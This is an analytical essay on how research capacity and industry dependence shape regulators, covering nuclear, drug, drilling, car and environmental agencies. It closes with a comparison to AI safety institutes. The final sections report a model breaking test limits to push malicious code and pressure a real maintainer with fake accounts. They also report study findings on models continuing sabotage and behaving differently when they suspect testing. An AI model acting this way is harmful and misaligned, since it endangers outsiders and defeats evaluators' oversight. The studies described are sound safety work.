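That expertise was the safeguard the advisers cared about most. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Review and Evaluation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Safety Research Program*, published the month of the meeting, warned that for some subjects the only outside experts might not be independent enough of the licensees, and that the NRC might then have to sponsor research just to keep its own staff competent. The committee thought this was necessary in very few areas, such as reactor fuel. It also disagreed with people who claimed that nuclear power was too well established to raise new safety questions, which was close to Johnson's argument.

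### Samples and data that companies own

Some experiments need the industry's help, however much money the regulator has. By 2001 American reactors were using two new cladding alloys, M5 and Zirlo. The NRC's research office had received information suggesting that similar alloys became brittle much faster than the older material during a loss of cooling water, though the manufacturers had data indicating that their alloys might not have this problem. The NRC wanted to test both alloys at Argonne National Laboratory and asked the manufacturers for new tubes and used fuel rods.

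According to Lyman, the manufacturers "were not enthusiastic" at a public meeting that February. He also reported that the Energy Department was not being very cooperative about another request for samples of used fuel containing plutonium. The department had invested in that fuel and planned to have its own laboratory at Oak Ridge test it. The 1974 law required the department to help the NRC with information and facilities, but this did not guarantee prompt cooperation.

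Argonne eventually tested both alloys despite the manufacturers' reluctance, and the NRC published the main results in 2008. It is unclear how much of the seven years was due to that reluctance, since the experiments themselves were slow. But any delay favored the companies, because reactors were already running on their fuel. Lyman proposed making independent testing a routine part of approving a new fuel, which would give companies a reason to hand over samples quickly.

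Secrecy is a related problem. McGaffigan said that NRC staff were constantly judging confidential submissions on fuel, computer codes and risk, and that the advisory committee was almost the only outside check. Powers thought the worst difficulty was with companies' own calculations of their plants' overall risk, which the agency was using for more and more decisions. He had no solution. His colleague Graham Wallis suggested challenging the industry directly. He argued that mature technologies tend to be open, so a company that had to conceal part of its method might be less certain of it than it claimed.

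Secrecy also makes it hard to know how much safety research companies do. The National Academies could not accurately estimate what the reactor manufacturers were spending on it in the mid-1980s, beyond saying that it was probably tens of millions of dollars. A regulator that plans to rely on industry research instead of its own would need a more accurate estimate.

### Pressure on a containment study

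The most serious allegation at the 2001 meeting was about the findings. Lyman read out a statement by Kenneth Bergeron, a physicist who had recently retired from Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Bergeron had helped write an NRC-funded study of *ice condenser* reactors, which have smaller and weaker containment buildings than most. Baskets of ice inside are supposed to condense the steam from a broken pipe before the pressure gets too high.

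The ice does not help with hydrogen, which forms when overheated cladding reacts with steam and can explode. These plants therefore have electric igniters that burn off the hydrogen in small amounts, but the igniters don't work in a complete power failure.

"I personally resisted pressure to whitewash the issues for four years," Bergeron said in the statement. He claimed managers repeatedly asked the team to look harder at issues that might make the results more favorable, while issues likely to reveal more problems got little attention. He believed the published study substantially understated the danger.

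The kind of pressure he described could distort a study without anyone falsifying a number. Suppose that the true chance of a containment failure is 10%, and that a first estimate contains ten errors. Five of them each raise the estimate by a tenth and the other five each lower it by a tenth. The errors nearly cancel, and the estimate is

10% × 1.1⁵ × 0.9⁵ = 9.5%.

If managers ask the team to find and correct only the five errors that make the plant look worse, the estimate becomes

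10% × 0.9⁵ = 5.9%.

Every correction is right, and the answer is much less accurate than before. A reviewer who checked only the corrections would find nothing wrong.

The published study, *Assessment of the DCH Issue for Plants with Ice Condenser Containments* (Pilch, Bergeron and Gregory, 2000), nevertheless found that no ice condenser plant could withstand all the credible hydrogen explosions in a power failure. It estimated the chance that a core-melt accident would break the containment early at between 0.35% and 5.8% for most of the plants and 13.9% for the McGuire plant in North Carolina. It also concluded that the plants generally met the NRC's safety goals without any changes. Bergeron complained that the numbers should have been worse, but outsiders could not easily judge by how much.

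Both men had causes to advance. Lyman's institute was worried about a plan to use plutonium fuel at McGuire and another ice condenser plant. Bergeron wrote *Tritium on Ice*, a 2002 book opposing the production of material for nuclear weapons at a third such plant. Moltz's (2002) review, also titled *Tritium on Ice*, reports Bergeron's broader view that pressure from industry, the Energy Department and Congress had made it impossible for the NRC to do its job. Bergeron added that this was "not a tale of dark deeds". According to Marston (2003), in *Skating on Thin Ice*, the book also describes how Sandia pushed out David Williams, its chief expert on containment, after he questioned a study of a severe kind of meltdown. That account also comes from Bergeron, so it does not independently corroborate his view.

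Nobody at the meeting responded to the charge, the Commission's follow-up memo did not mention it, and the NRC appears never to have answered it publicly. An investigation might have cleared the managers, but without one, the best evidence of whether the charge was true is what the agency did with the study.

The Sandia work had a considerable effect, though slowly. According to the NRC's *Issue 189*, the agency's staff had been looking into relaxing some hydrogen requirements when the work drew attention to a weakness in the existing ones. It put the chance of early containment failure during a power failure at about 90%, significantly higher than an earlier official study had assumed. In December 2002 the research office told the licensing office that plants should have backup power for some of their igniters, which are essentially diesel-engine glow plugs and could run on a battery or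 portable generator.

The licensing staff at first planned to order the change, then decided to write a rule, and in late 2004 began to favor voluntary action by the utilities. Their analysis found that backup power might bring a substantial safety benefit at a justifiable cost for the ice condenser plants, and that the voluntary measures would provide most of that benefit. In June 2007 the NRC accepted the companies' commitments and planned inspections to verify them. The companies acted on the research office's unfavorable findings, but the process took seven years and produced no binding rule. The cladding research had a similar outcome.

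The pressure that Bergeron described came from the NRC, not directly from industry. Sandia depended on the agency, which by 1986 was giving it about $24 million a year, more than a fifth of the research program. Bergeron said that cuts in research on severe accidents had a chilling effect on contractors' objectivity. Lyman thought that some research staff tended to put a more favorable light on findings that conflicted with the NRC's earlier decisions. An agency that has licensed a reactor may want to defend its judgment even without pressure from the owner. Separating the research office from industry would not remove that motive, and buying research from outside laboratories may increase its effect, because a contractor can lose its funding more easily than a civil servant can lose a job.

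Another allegation followed two years later. The Las Vegas Sun's *Study on tunnel fire prompts investigation* reported that the NRC's inspector general was investigating whether staff had improperly influenced a study by NIST. The NRC had hired NIST to find out whether a container of nuclear waste would have survived a 2001 fire in a Baltimore rail tunnel, and NIST had concluded that it would. The allegation does not show that this conclusion was wrong, but the investigation illustrates a useful safeguard, since an inspector general can question managers who would be reluctant to investigate themselves.

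### People who change sides

Many regulators later work for the companies they used to regulate. They might go easy on a future employer, which economists call the *quid pro quo* explanation. Under the *schooling* explanation, the prospect of a job instead makes regulators more demanding and leads them to learn the rules thoroughly, because companies pay well for people who understand what the regulator wants.

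*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, uses online résumés to trace how a large sample of American bank regulators moved in and out of private jobs. More regulators left for the private sector when the economy was booming, and at times and in states where enforcement was more intense. If they had been trading leniency for jobs, one would expect more to leave when and where enforcement was weaker. The economists concluded that the schooling explanation fits the pattern better, but a pattern across states does not show how any individual treated a future employer.

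Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) that financial firms tended to become less risky, by market and accounting measures, after hiring a former regulator. This suggests that firms were hiring for expertise, but some may also have been paying for past favors. Firms that had already decided to be more careful may have been more likely to hire former regulators.

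In *Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers* (2016), Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad followed 55 medical reviewers who had assessed drugs for cancer and blood diseases between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the FDA, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies, which is 58% of those who left and 27% of all the reviewers. The study did not examine the reviewers' decisions, so it shows that the opportunity for favoritism is common but not how often reviewers take it. It also lacks a comparison group, which matters because specialists in cancer drugs who leave the government have few job options unconnected to the industry.

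The strongest evidence of bias comes from patents. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and to other firms that might have hired them. Patent examiners are a closer parallel to FDA reviewers than bank supervisors are, because they are technical staff who judge individual companies' applications.

None of this research covers people who run experiments for a regulator. A scientist's chances of a good job in industry depend partly on published work, which other scientists can check, so a reputation for soft findings could hurt those chances. Reviewers leave a less public record. But a small field has few employers, and a scientist who expects to need one of them may avoid an awkward topic. At the FDA's biologics center, where the same person does both research and review, both incentives would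 apply. One could test this by comparing the projects and published findings of scientists who later joined companies with those of colleagues who stayed, much as Tabakovic and Wollmann compared examiners' decisions.

People also move between the regulator and its contractors and advisers, though this gets less attention. Powers, who presented the advisory committee's praise for the NRC's research, worked at Sandia, one of the main laboratories doing that research. He was there for his expertise, and committee members without such ties would have been hard to find. But the people judging the program often depended on it too, as a scientist who had seen an NRC manager soften a Sandia report would have known.

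### Which route has the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for dependence on companies' data and materials, which appears in several agencies and can arise whatever people's motives are. In the polio vaccine and 737 MAX cases, officials approved something dangerous partly because they had not seen information that the company had, whereas the cladding manufacturers only delayed the NRC. A regulator with its own scientists is better placed to know what to ask for, but it still needs the legal power to insist on getting it.

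Fees probably contributed to the later decline in the NRC's research and gave the agency reasons to neglect questions that no current licensee wanted to pay for, but there is little sign that they changed its findings. The FDA's generic drug program suggests that the terms of a fee matter more than the fact that industry pays it, since a written commitment to research gives that research some protection when budgets are tight.

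The evidence of bias is weakest for joint research, because the NRC's best-known joint programs produced results that the industry disliked. A partnership that quietly avoided a difficult subject would not have become well known, though. Studies of job-switching have much better data, but they measure the wrong people and their results conflict. Only one man, Bergeron, has testified directly that someone tried to change a research finding, and the agency did not answer his account. If managers do pressure contractors, the public evidence would still look roughly like this, because most of the people who could confirm it need the next contract.

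## Regulators with no laboratory, a separate one, or one abolished

The NRC, FDA, FAA and NIST all do or buy research, so we cannot learn from them how a regulator manages without it. Other agencies allow a rough comparison. The American offshore drilling and car safety regulators had too little expertise when they most needed it. Europe's medicines regulator relies on national laboratories. France and the United States each reorganized a large research body in 2025 to bring its scientists closer to the officials who make decisions.

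### The offshore drilling regulator

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for almost three months. The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an Interior Department agency that also collected the government's income from offshore oil. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster thought collecting this income gave MMS "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

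Hours before the blowout, the crew ran a *negative-pressure test*, lowering the pressure inside the well to see whether oil or gas would leak in past the cement meant to seal the bottom. The pressure in the drill pipe rose, which was a warning, but the crew accepted a harmless explanation. MMS had never required this test or told companies how to do it, and it had no detailed rules for testing the cement, according to the National Commission's 2011 report.

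MMS based many of its rules on standards from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which both sets technical standards for the oil industry and lobbies for it. Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reports the commission's view that the lobbying made API a less reliable standard-setter. API had also spent years fighting a type of safety management rule that other countries used. MMS lacked the knowledge to write better standards itself, so this was information capture.

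MMS did buy some research. A *blowout preventer* is a stack of valves on the sea floor, with blades meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well in an emergency. In 2002 a contractor told MMS it could confirm that the blades would cut the pipe in deep water on only three of 14 new rigs. The agency then required companies to show that theirs would work, but it did not have enough staff to follow through, and the MMS engineer who approved BP's drilling permit later testified that he had not asked for the evidence. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) concluded that nobody had designed or tested Macondo's preventer for the conditions it probably faced.

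In KUNC's *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched* (2011), Bob Graham, co-chair of the oil spill commission, says that regulators were "consistently outmatched" and that the Interior Department lacked in-house expertise. The commission wanted the safety office to rely more on science, pay enough to attract good technical staff and become more independent. It mainly described a shortage of engineers, which a laboratory might have eased by making the jobs more attractive.

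More expertise at MMS might not have prevented the blowout. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Panel*, the commission concluded that better management by BP and its two main contractors "would almost certainly" have prevented it. A stricter regulator could have required the pressure test and specified what counted as passing, but the crew would still have had to read the result correctly. The government required the test in October 2010, but the same rules adopted an API document on cementing, so the agency still depended partly on the industry's standards.

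### Borrowing engineers from NASA

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had its own test center in Ohio but little expertise in software. In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and some pedals stuck. Critics suspected that electronic faults could also make cars accelerate, since electronics had replaced the cable between the pedal and the throttle in newer models. Congressional investigators reported that NHTSA officials had told them the agency had no electrical or software engineers.

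NHTSA asked NASA to investigate whether faulty electronics had caused unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. Over ten months, NASA engineers examined the circuits, checked more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's software and helped expose cars to strong electromagnetic radiation. In February 2011 the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NASA had found no evidence that faulty electronics had caused large unintended accelerations. NHTSA planned research on the reliability and security of electronic controls, and considered requiring a system that lets the brake override the accelerator.

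Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said that "the verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause for unintended acceleration in Toyotas, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) had not proved that. NASA's engineers found no fault that explained the reports of acceleration, but nobody can test every state of such a complex system.

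Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that worked with lawyers suing Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how it and NASA had reached their conclusions. In 2013, an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash. Michael Barr, an engineer who had studied Toyota's software for the plaintiffs, testified that it had serious flaws and that the company had wrongly told NASA the computer's memory could correct its own errors. Toyota disputed his conclusions, and a jury's verdict does not settle an engineering question. But if Barr was right, even the skilled engineers NHTSA borrowed from NASA had relied on Toyota for an important fact.

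The National Academies reviewed the affair in 2012 and found that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation but couldn't answer the public's concerns convincingly by itself. Its experts thought it unrealistic for NHTSA to employ specialists in every part of a changing field and recommended a standing advisory panel on electronics and software. NHTSA did obtain a competent study from NASA within a year, which partly contradicts Cohen and Levinthal's view that organizations can't buy expertise when they need it. But NASA's engineers went back to their own work, and a panel that meets occasionally would be a poor substitute for staff who can follow up every complaint.

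### A medicines regulator that uses other countries' laboratories

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has no laboratories of its own. Two national medicines agencies usually lead the assessment of each new drug, a committee of national experts votes on it, and the European Commission grants the license. A network of official control laboratories tests samples of medicines on the market. Some national agencies do a good deal of research. Germany's Paul Ehrlich Institute, for example, reviews vaccines and runs laboratories, much as the FDA's biologics center does.

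EMA and the FDA usually agree on drug approvals. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, describes a comparison by officials of both agencies, covering 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. The FDA at first declined eight drugs that EMA had approved, but later approved all eight. EMA at first declined one cancer drug that the FDA had approved, and later approved it. After companies had resubmitted applications and asked for second reviews, the agencies disagreed on only two drugs, or 2%, both of which only EMA had approved.

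One was ataluren, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In March 2025 the European Commission declined to renew its license because further trials had not confirmed that it worked. This case favors the FDA, but it depended on interpreting clinical trials, and laboratory research helps little with that.

Agreement varied in other comparisons. The FDA found that the two agencies reached the same outcome on 95% of the generic drug applications that companies sent to both between 2017 and 2020, but it did not check whether the companies had submitted the same data. Schneider (2022), in *Study*, reports that they agreed on nearly two-thirds of requests for special programs that speed up promising drugs. Officials decide on those requests early, when there is less evidence.

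High agreement is less informative than it looks, because most applications succeed. If each agency approved a share *a* of applications at random, they would agree on a share of

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

With *a* at 95%, that comes to 90.5%, close to the agencies' actual rate of agreement on their first decisions. Even if they agreed well above chance, both could have made the same mistake, since they often see the same company's trials. The agencies also talk to each other, and EMA suggests that joint expert groups, on subjects such as vaccines and factory inspections, may help explain why their decisions match.

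The studies compare two systems that both have access to laboratories, and they count approvals rather than manufacturing faults, so they can't show that the FDA's laboratories add nothing. A more useful study would compare how many contaminated or badly made products each system let through and how quickly it found them.

### France merges its experts with its regulator

Until 2025 France divided nuclear oversight between two bodies. The Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) inspected plants and made decisions, while the Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN) did research and gave ASN technical advice. Part of IRSN grew out of a body attached to France's Atomic Energy Commission, which develops nuclear technology (Assemblée nationale, 2023). France had thus separated its safety experts from the promoters of nuclear power, as Congress did when it created the NRC.

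In February 2023 the government unexpectedly announced that it would break up the institute and move its safety experts into the regulator. After more than a year of resistance, parliament passed a law in May 2024 merging the two. The merged body, the Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR), opened on January 1, 2025. According to another record from the Assemblée nationale, it was to combine about 1,600 staff from the institute with 500 from the old regulator. Nearly all of the institute's work moved to the new authority, but its service for measuring workers' radiation doses went to the Atomic Energy Commission.

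Supporters wanted quicker and simpler oversight as France prepared to build new reactors. In a 2023 study, parliament's science office presented the merger's main purpose as preventing accidents. The law's title, as given by ASNR (2026), describes the reform as a response to "the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry". This gave opponents reason to suspect that speed was an important aim, though it doesn't show that the merger weakened safety.

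CGT Équipement's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* argued that the people who decide should not control the experts who assess the risk. When the institute (IRSN) and the regulator (ASN) were separate, anyone could compare the institute's published advice with the regulator's decision. A merged body can settle disagreements between assessors and decision-makers in private. The law is meant to limit this by requiring the merged body, ASNR, to distinguish between staff who assess a question and staff who prepare the decision.

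American experience gives both sides some support. The AEC's secrecy about its cooling tests and the treatment of Bernice Eddy's warnings make the union's concern reasonable. But the NRC's research and licensing offices cooperated poorly even though they were in the same agency. A separate institute could have the same problem, although its advice would be harder to suppress.

It is too early to know which effect is stronger in France. The board of the new authority, ASNR, described it as "fully operational" in its annual report on March 1, 2026. ASNR said it still had to merge its information systems and set up a scientific council to advise on its research, and it planned to send parliament a second report on the merger. These are ASNR's own assessments, and no independent evaluation appears to exist yet. La Gazette nucléaire's *Des acteurs du programme nucléaire pour évaluer le soutien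 aux ENR électriques* calls the merger forced and objects that ASNR's chair used to run the national nuclear waste agency, whose planned underground waste site ASNR must judge.

### The EPA closes its research office

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also moved its scientists closer to its rule-writers in 2025, but lost many of the scientists in the process. Since the agency's creation in 1970, the Office of Research and Development had done most of its research, separately from the offices that regulate air, water and chemicals. The House Science Committee's *Advancing Environmental Protection Through Science and Technology* (2026) notes that outside reviewers had criticized the office's isolation from the needs of the rest of the agency. It also describes a law that reserves 15% of the EPA's research money for long-term work, a protection that the NRC's anticipatory research lacked.

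In May 2025 the EPA announced that many of the researchers would move to the regulatory offices and the rest would join a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, which reports to the agency's head. Maureen Gwinn, a toxicologist who helps to lead the new office, defends the change on behalf of the EPA in *Draft Opening Testimony* (2026). She says that it connects research more closely to the agency's legal duties and that the regulatory offices now have more scientists than before.

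The total number of researchers fell, however. *Where the 'Fork' took a bite out of EPA* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that the old office had about 1,500 staff, 456 of whom accepted an offer to resign. The campaign group Earthjustice Action puts the planned size of the new office at 542. By April 2026 only 124 researchers remained in the old one, according to *How the Trump Administration Ended Independent Science at the E.P.A* (Friedman, 2026). They had to choose between giving up their work to move and losing their jobs. The same article reports that a doctor specializing in lung health had moved to a finance office. Whatever the merits of putting researchers beside regulators, an agency can hardly use a lung specialist's knowledge in a finance office.

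#### The end of the toxicity program

The old office also ran the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which estimated how much of a chemical people can safely be exposed to. Its more than 500 assessments support rules and permits across the country. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us*, the EPA used to say on its website that it had deliberately put the program in the research office to keep the estimates impartial and independent of the offices that used them. France's unions made much the same argument for a separate institute.

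On April 27, 2026, the EPA's deputy head, David Fotouhi, gave the work of assessing toxicity to the regulatory offices. Fotouhi (2026) argues in *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* that estimating toxicity involves policy judgments as well as science. Officials must decide, for example, how large a safety margin to allow, and each office follows a different law. The EPA's pesticide office already does its own assessments. Until 1996 the regulatory offices drafted all the IRIS summaries, so his decision partly restored an older system.

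Fotouhi also thinks the program piled one cautious assumption on another. A common method takes a dose that did not harm animals and divides it by a safety factor for each uncertainty:

safe dose for people = safe dose for animals ÷ (*F*₁ × *F*₂ × …).

Suppose rats tolerate 90 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, gives an official value of 0.9 milligrams. If the true factors were both 3, the safe dose would be 10 milligrams, and the official value would be about 11 times too low. But scientists rarely know the true factors, and if they were both 20, the official value would be four times too high.

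His main example is ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilizes medical equipment. Critics say the official value for it was at least 10,000 times lower than the level that occurs naturally in the human body. But the two statistical choices he identifies made the value at most five times too low, so correcting them would still leave it at least 2,000 times below the natural level.

Fotouhi used to represent a company that uses the gas, according to ProPublica. The EPA says he has complied with all applicable ethics rules and that his memo does not allow anyone to ignore regulations. ProPublica also reports that the National Academies criticized the program's reviews more than a decade ago and later found "significant progress".

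#### Did industry cause the closure?

This case, in which industry wanted a change and got it, comes closer to corrosive capture than anything at the NRC or FDA. Lavelle (2025) reports in *Dismantling EPA's Scientific Arm Fulfills Key Chemical Industry Goal* that in January 2025 more than 80 industry groups asked the EPA's new head to stop relying on the research office's chemical assessments. The manufacturers' association NAM welcomed the end of the program.

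That does not show that the lobbying caused the closure. The lobbyists had not asked for the layoffs, and the administration was cutting staff throughout the government. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) reports that the agency's total staff fell by nearly 23%, from 16,155 to 12,448. The evidence of industry capture is therefore stronger for the toxicity program, which industry had specifically attacked, than for the closure of the whole office.

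#### What has happened since

EPA scientists published 61 peer-reviewed papers between January and early May 2026, a rate that would bring the year's total to 54% of the 339 published in 2024, according to Eos' *Number of Scientific Publications from EPA Authors Has Dropped During Trump Administration* (2026). The count comes from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that opposes the cuts. Papers often appear years after the research, so an immediate drop probably reflects departing staff leaving work unpublished more than a decline in new experiments. Eos also reports that managers told some scientists to pause publication.

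Political appointees now have more influence over the research. An internal memo required the new office's scientific activities to have the support of "appropriate political leadership". Gwinn told Congress in June 2026 that she had written it to make sure the research matched the administration's priorities, according to Nextgov's *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (2026). She acknowledged some project delays and said it was too early to say whether EPA science had become better or worse.

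Some of the losses are easier to identify. EPA scientists completed an assessment of PFNA, one of the long-lasting "forever chemicals", in April 2025, but the agency has not published it. The inspector general found that the agency still had to decide who would look after more than 41,000 terabytes of the old office's data. Mulkey (2026) reports in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that the agency's estimates of this risk were also missing in 2026, but that may have a different cause.

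### Why the comparison is weak

| Regulator | Research capacity | Outcome | Evidence that capacity mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMS (offshore drilling) | A few contracts and too few engineers | Missing rules before the 2010 blowout | Moderate for expertise, weak for a laboratory |
| NHTSA (cars) | A test center without software specialists | Needed NASA to investigate Toyota | Moderate |
| EMA (medicines) | National agencies' laboratories | Final decisions matched the FDA's on 98% of drugs | Very weak, because both systems have laboratories |
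| ASNR (French nuclear) | A separate institute, merged in 2025 | No independent evaluation yet | None yet |
| EPA (environment) | A large office, closed from 2025 | Fewer papers and an unpublished assessment | Strong for lost output, none yet for worse rules |

These regulators differ in much more than research. MMS was short of money for nearly everything, including inspectors. An agency that can afford a laboratory can usually afford better reviewers too, so a comparison may credit the laboratory with the effect of a larger budget. The EPA cut researchers and other staff at the same time, so a comparison may blame the loss of researchers for the effect of the other cuts. Staff losses at the NRC and FDA will make their records equally hard to interpret.

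American carmakers certify their own cars, so NHTSA usually investigates after people have bought them. The FDA can keep a drug off the market until the company answers its questions, so the same laboratory finding would protect more people at the FDA than at NHTSA.

The structure of the industry also affects how much research a regulator needs. Drug companies sell the same products in many countries, so a small regulator can benefit from the FDA's research without paying for it. In France, the state-owned company EDF operates all the nuclear power plants, so outside expertise is harder to find and independent tests are more valuable.

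Governments also tend to create or expand research programs after disasters. The US government gave its vaccine scientists a larger laboratory after the 1955 polio outbreak, and the FAA expanded its work on fuel tanks after TWA flight 800. Regulators with laboratories may therefore have more disasters in their past, which makes research look useless or harmful. But a comparison of accidents before and after a laboratory opened could give the laboratory too much credit, because companies also become more careful after a disaster and an unusually bad year is often followed by better ones anyway.

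Major accidents are also too rare to show whether a laboratory helps a regulator prevent them. If a regulator without a laboratory had a major accident once every 20 years on average, and a laboratory would halve that rate, the chance of 20 years without an accident would be *e*^(−1), or 37%, without the laboratory and *e*^(−0.5), or 61%, with it. An accident-free record over 20 years would therefore be only 1.6 times as likely with the laboratory as without it.

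Comparing individual decisions would be more informative. If the EPA's regulatory offices reassess chemicals for which the toxicity program had already published a safe level, outside scientists could compare two official judgments of the same chemical. Differences based on new experiments would support Fotouhi's case. If the offices raised nearly every safe level without new evidence, that would suggest the separate program had been protecting its estimates from pressure.

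## How AI safety institutes compare with the four bodies

The AI institutes are too new to have a record that outsiders could compare with the FDA's approvals or the EPA's safe levels. But their powers, funding and published work show which parts of the older agencies they resemble.

### Powers, money and access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Ministers created it without an act of Parliament, so it cannot compel companies to do anything. The Commerce Department set up the American center, CAISI, inside NIST in 2023 in much the same way, and gave it its current name in 2025. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with companies.

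The European Union's AI Office, which the European Commission opened in 2024, is a regulator. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, against the developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to demand information about a model, evaluate it, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

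The staff figures in the table and the British budget date from 2025.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A small team within NIST | More than 125 |
| Money | About £66 million a year | Up to $10 million to expand NIST's AI work, FY2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Legal basis | A decision by ministers | A decision by the Commerce Department | The AI Act |
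| Access to models | Companies agree to it | Companies agree to it, and an executive order has encouraged it since June 2026 | The office can require it |
| What it publishes | Test results, research papers, free testing software | Evaluations of named models, draft guidance on testing | Guidelines and a code of practice for developers |

The AI Office has legal powers like the NRC's and also buys outside expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of help with testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. AISI does far more of its own research but has no legal power to act on its findings.

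Voluntary access can still be extensive. For a study published in October 2026, AISI could read each model's full written reasoning and run the models with their cybersecurity filters off. The NRC had trouble getting cladding samples from manufacturers, even though it can refuse a license.

But a company can also release a model without giving an institute early access. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, after giving it only to American organizations for vetting. Jones reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British institute, AISI, which tested OpenAI's new Astra model the same week. Mythos 5.1 is among the models in the October study, so AISI got access only after the release.

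### An attack during a test

That study began with a failure in the institute's own testing. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. It had left the model's internet access on and its safety filters off, conditions that AISI's *Incident Report* describes as deliberately permissive. On July 28, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst of them, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Nobody was harmed, but AISI's summary of the study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), calls the incident serious.

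Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in its written reasoning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took the model's summary of its earlier work, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. They separately asked it whether an attack would harm a real person. As they added facts, Mythos 5 answered yes more often, but it continued to attack in every run, even after 16 additions. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

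The researchers think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", accepting weak evidence for whatever conclusion let it finish its task. They then put eight recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. None of the other six did so in more than 8%, and two never did.

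This work combines two of the older agencies' jobs. One is rechecking a developer's claims. Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5, and Anthropic suggests that changes in training reduced the biased reasoning. The institute got similar results but does not accept that they show better training. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which may be why they behaved well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the cause of the improvement as the main disagreement between the two reports. NRC staff who recheck a cooling calculation may get a different temperature from the company's, whereas here both sides agreed on the numbers but not on what had caused them.

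The other job is research by the people who do the testing. Four of the six people who wrote the study had also worked on *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which in April set out methods for testing whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. They resemble the FDA's researcher-reviewers, except that they cannot refuse an approval. In another round of tests, AISI had models take over an attempt at sabotage that was already under way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

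AISI worked closely with Anthropic on the incident. A few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts under agreed terms, and the two organizations discussed their findings before publishing separate reports on the same day. AISI also designed and ran its own experiments rather than only re-analyzing Anthropic's work. Its account of its own mistake deserves some credit, as did NIST's after the random number generator affair. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, a private nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for further review.

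### A private check on a company's safety case

METR was already doing confirmatory work on Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

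METR accepted the company's conclusion but rejected much of its reasoning. That result is useful because an argument that depends on models being weak will fail as they improve. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Like a regulator who re-analyzes a company's data, they could find gaps in the argument but not errors in the evidence behind it. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, whereas reactor owners have no veto over what the NRC publishes. Anthropic used neither right, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

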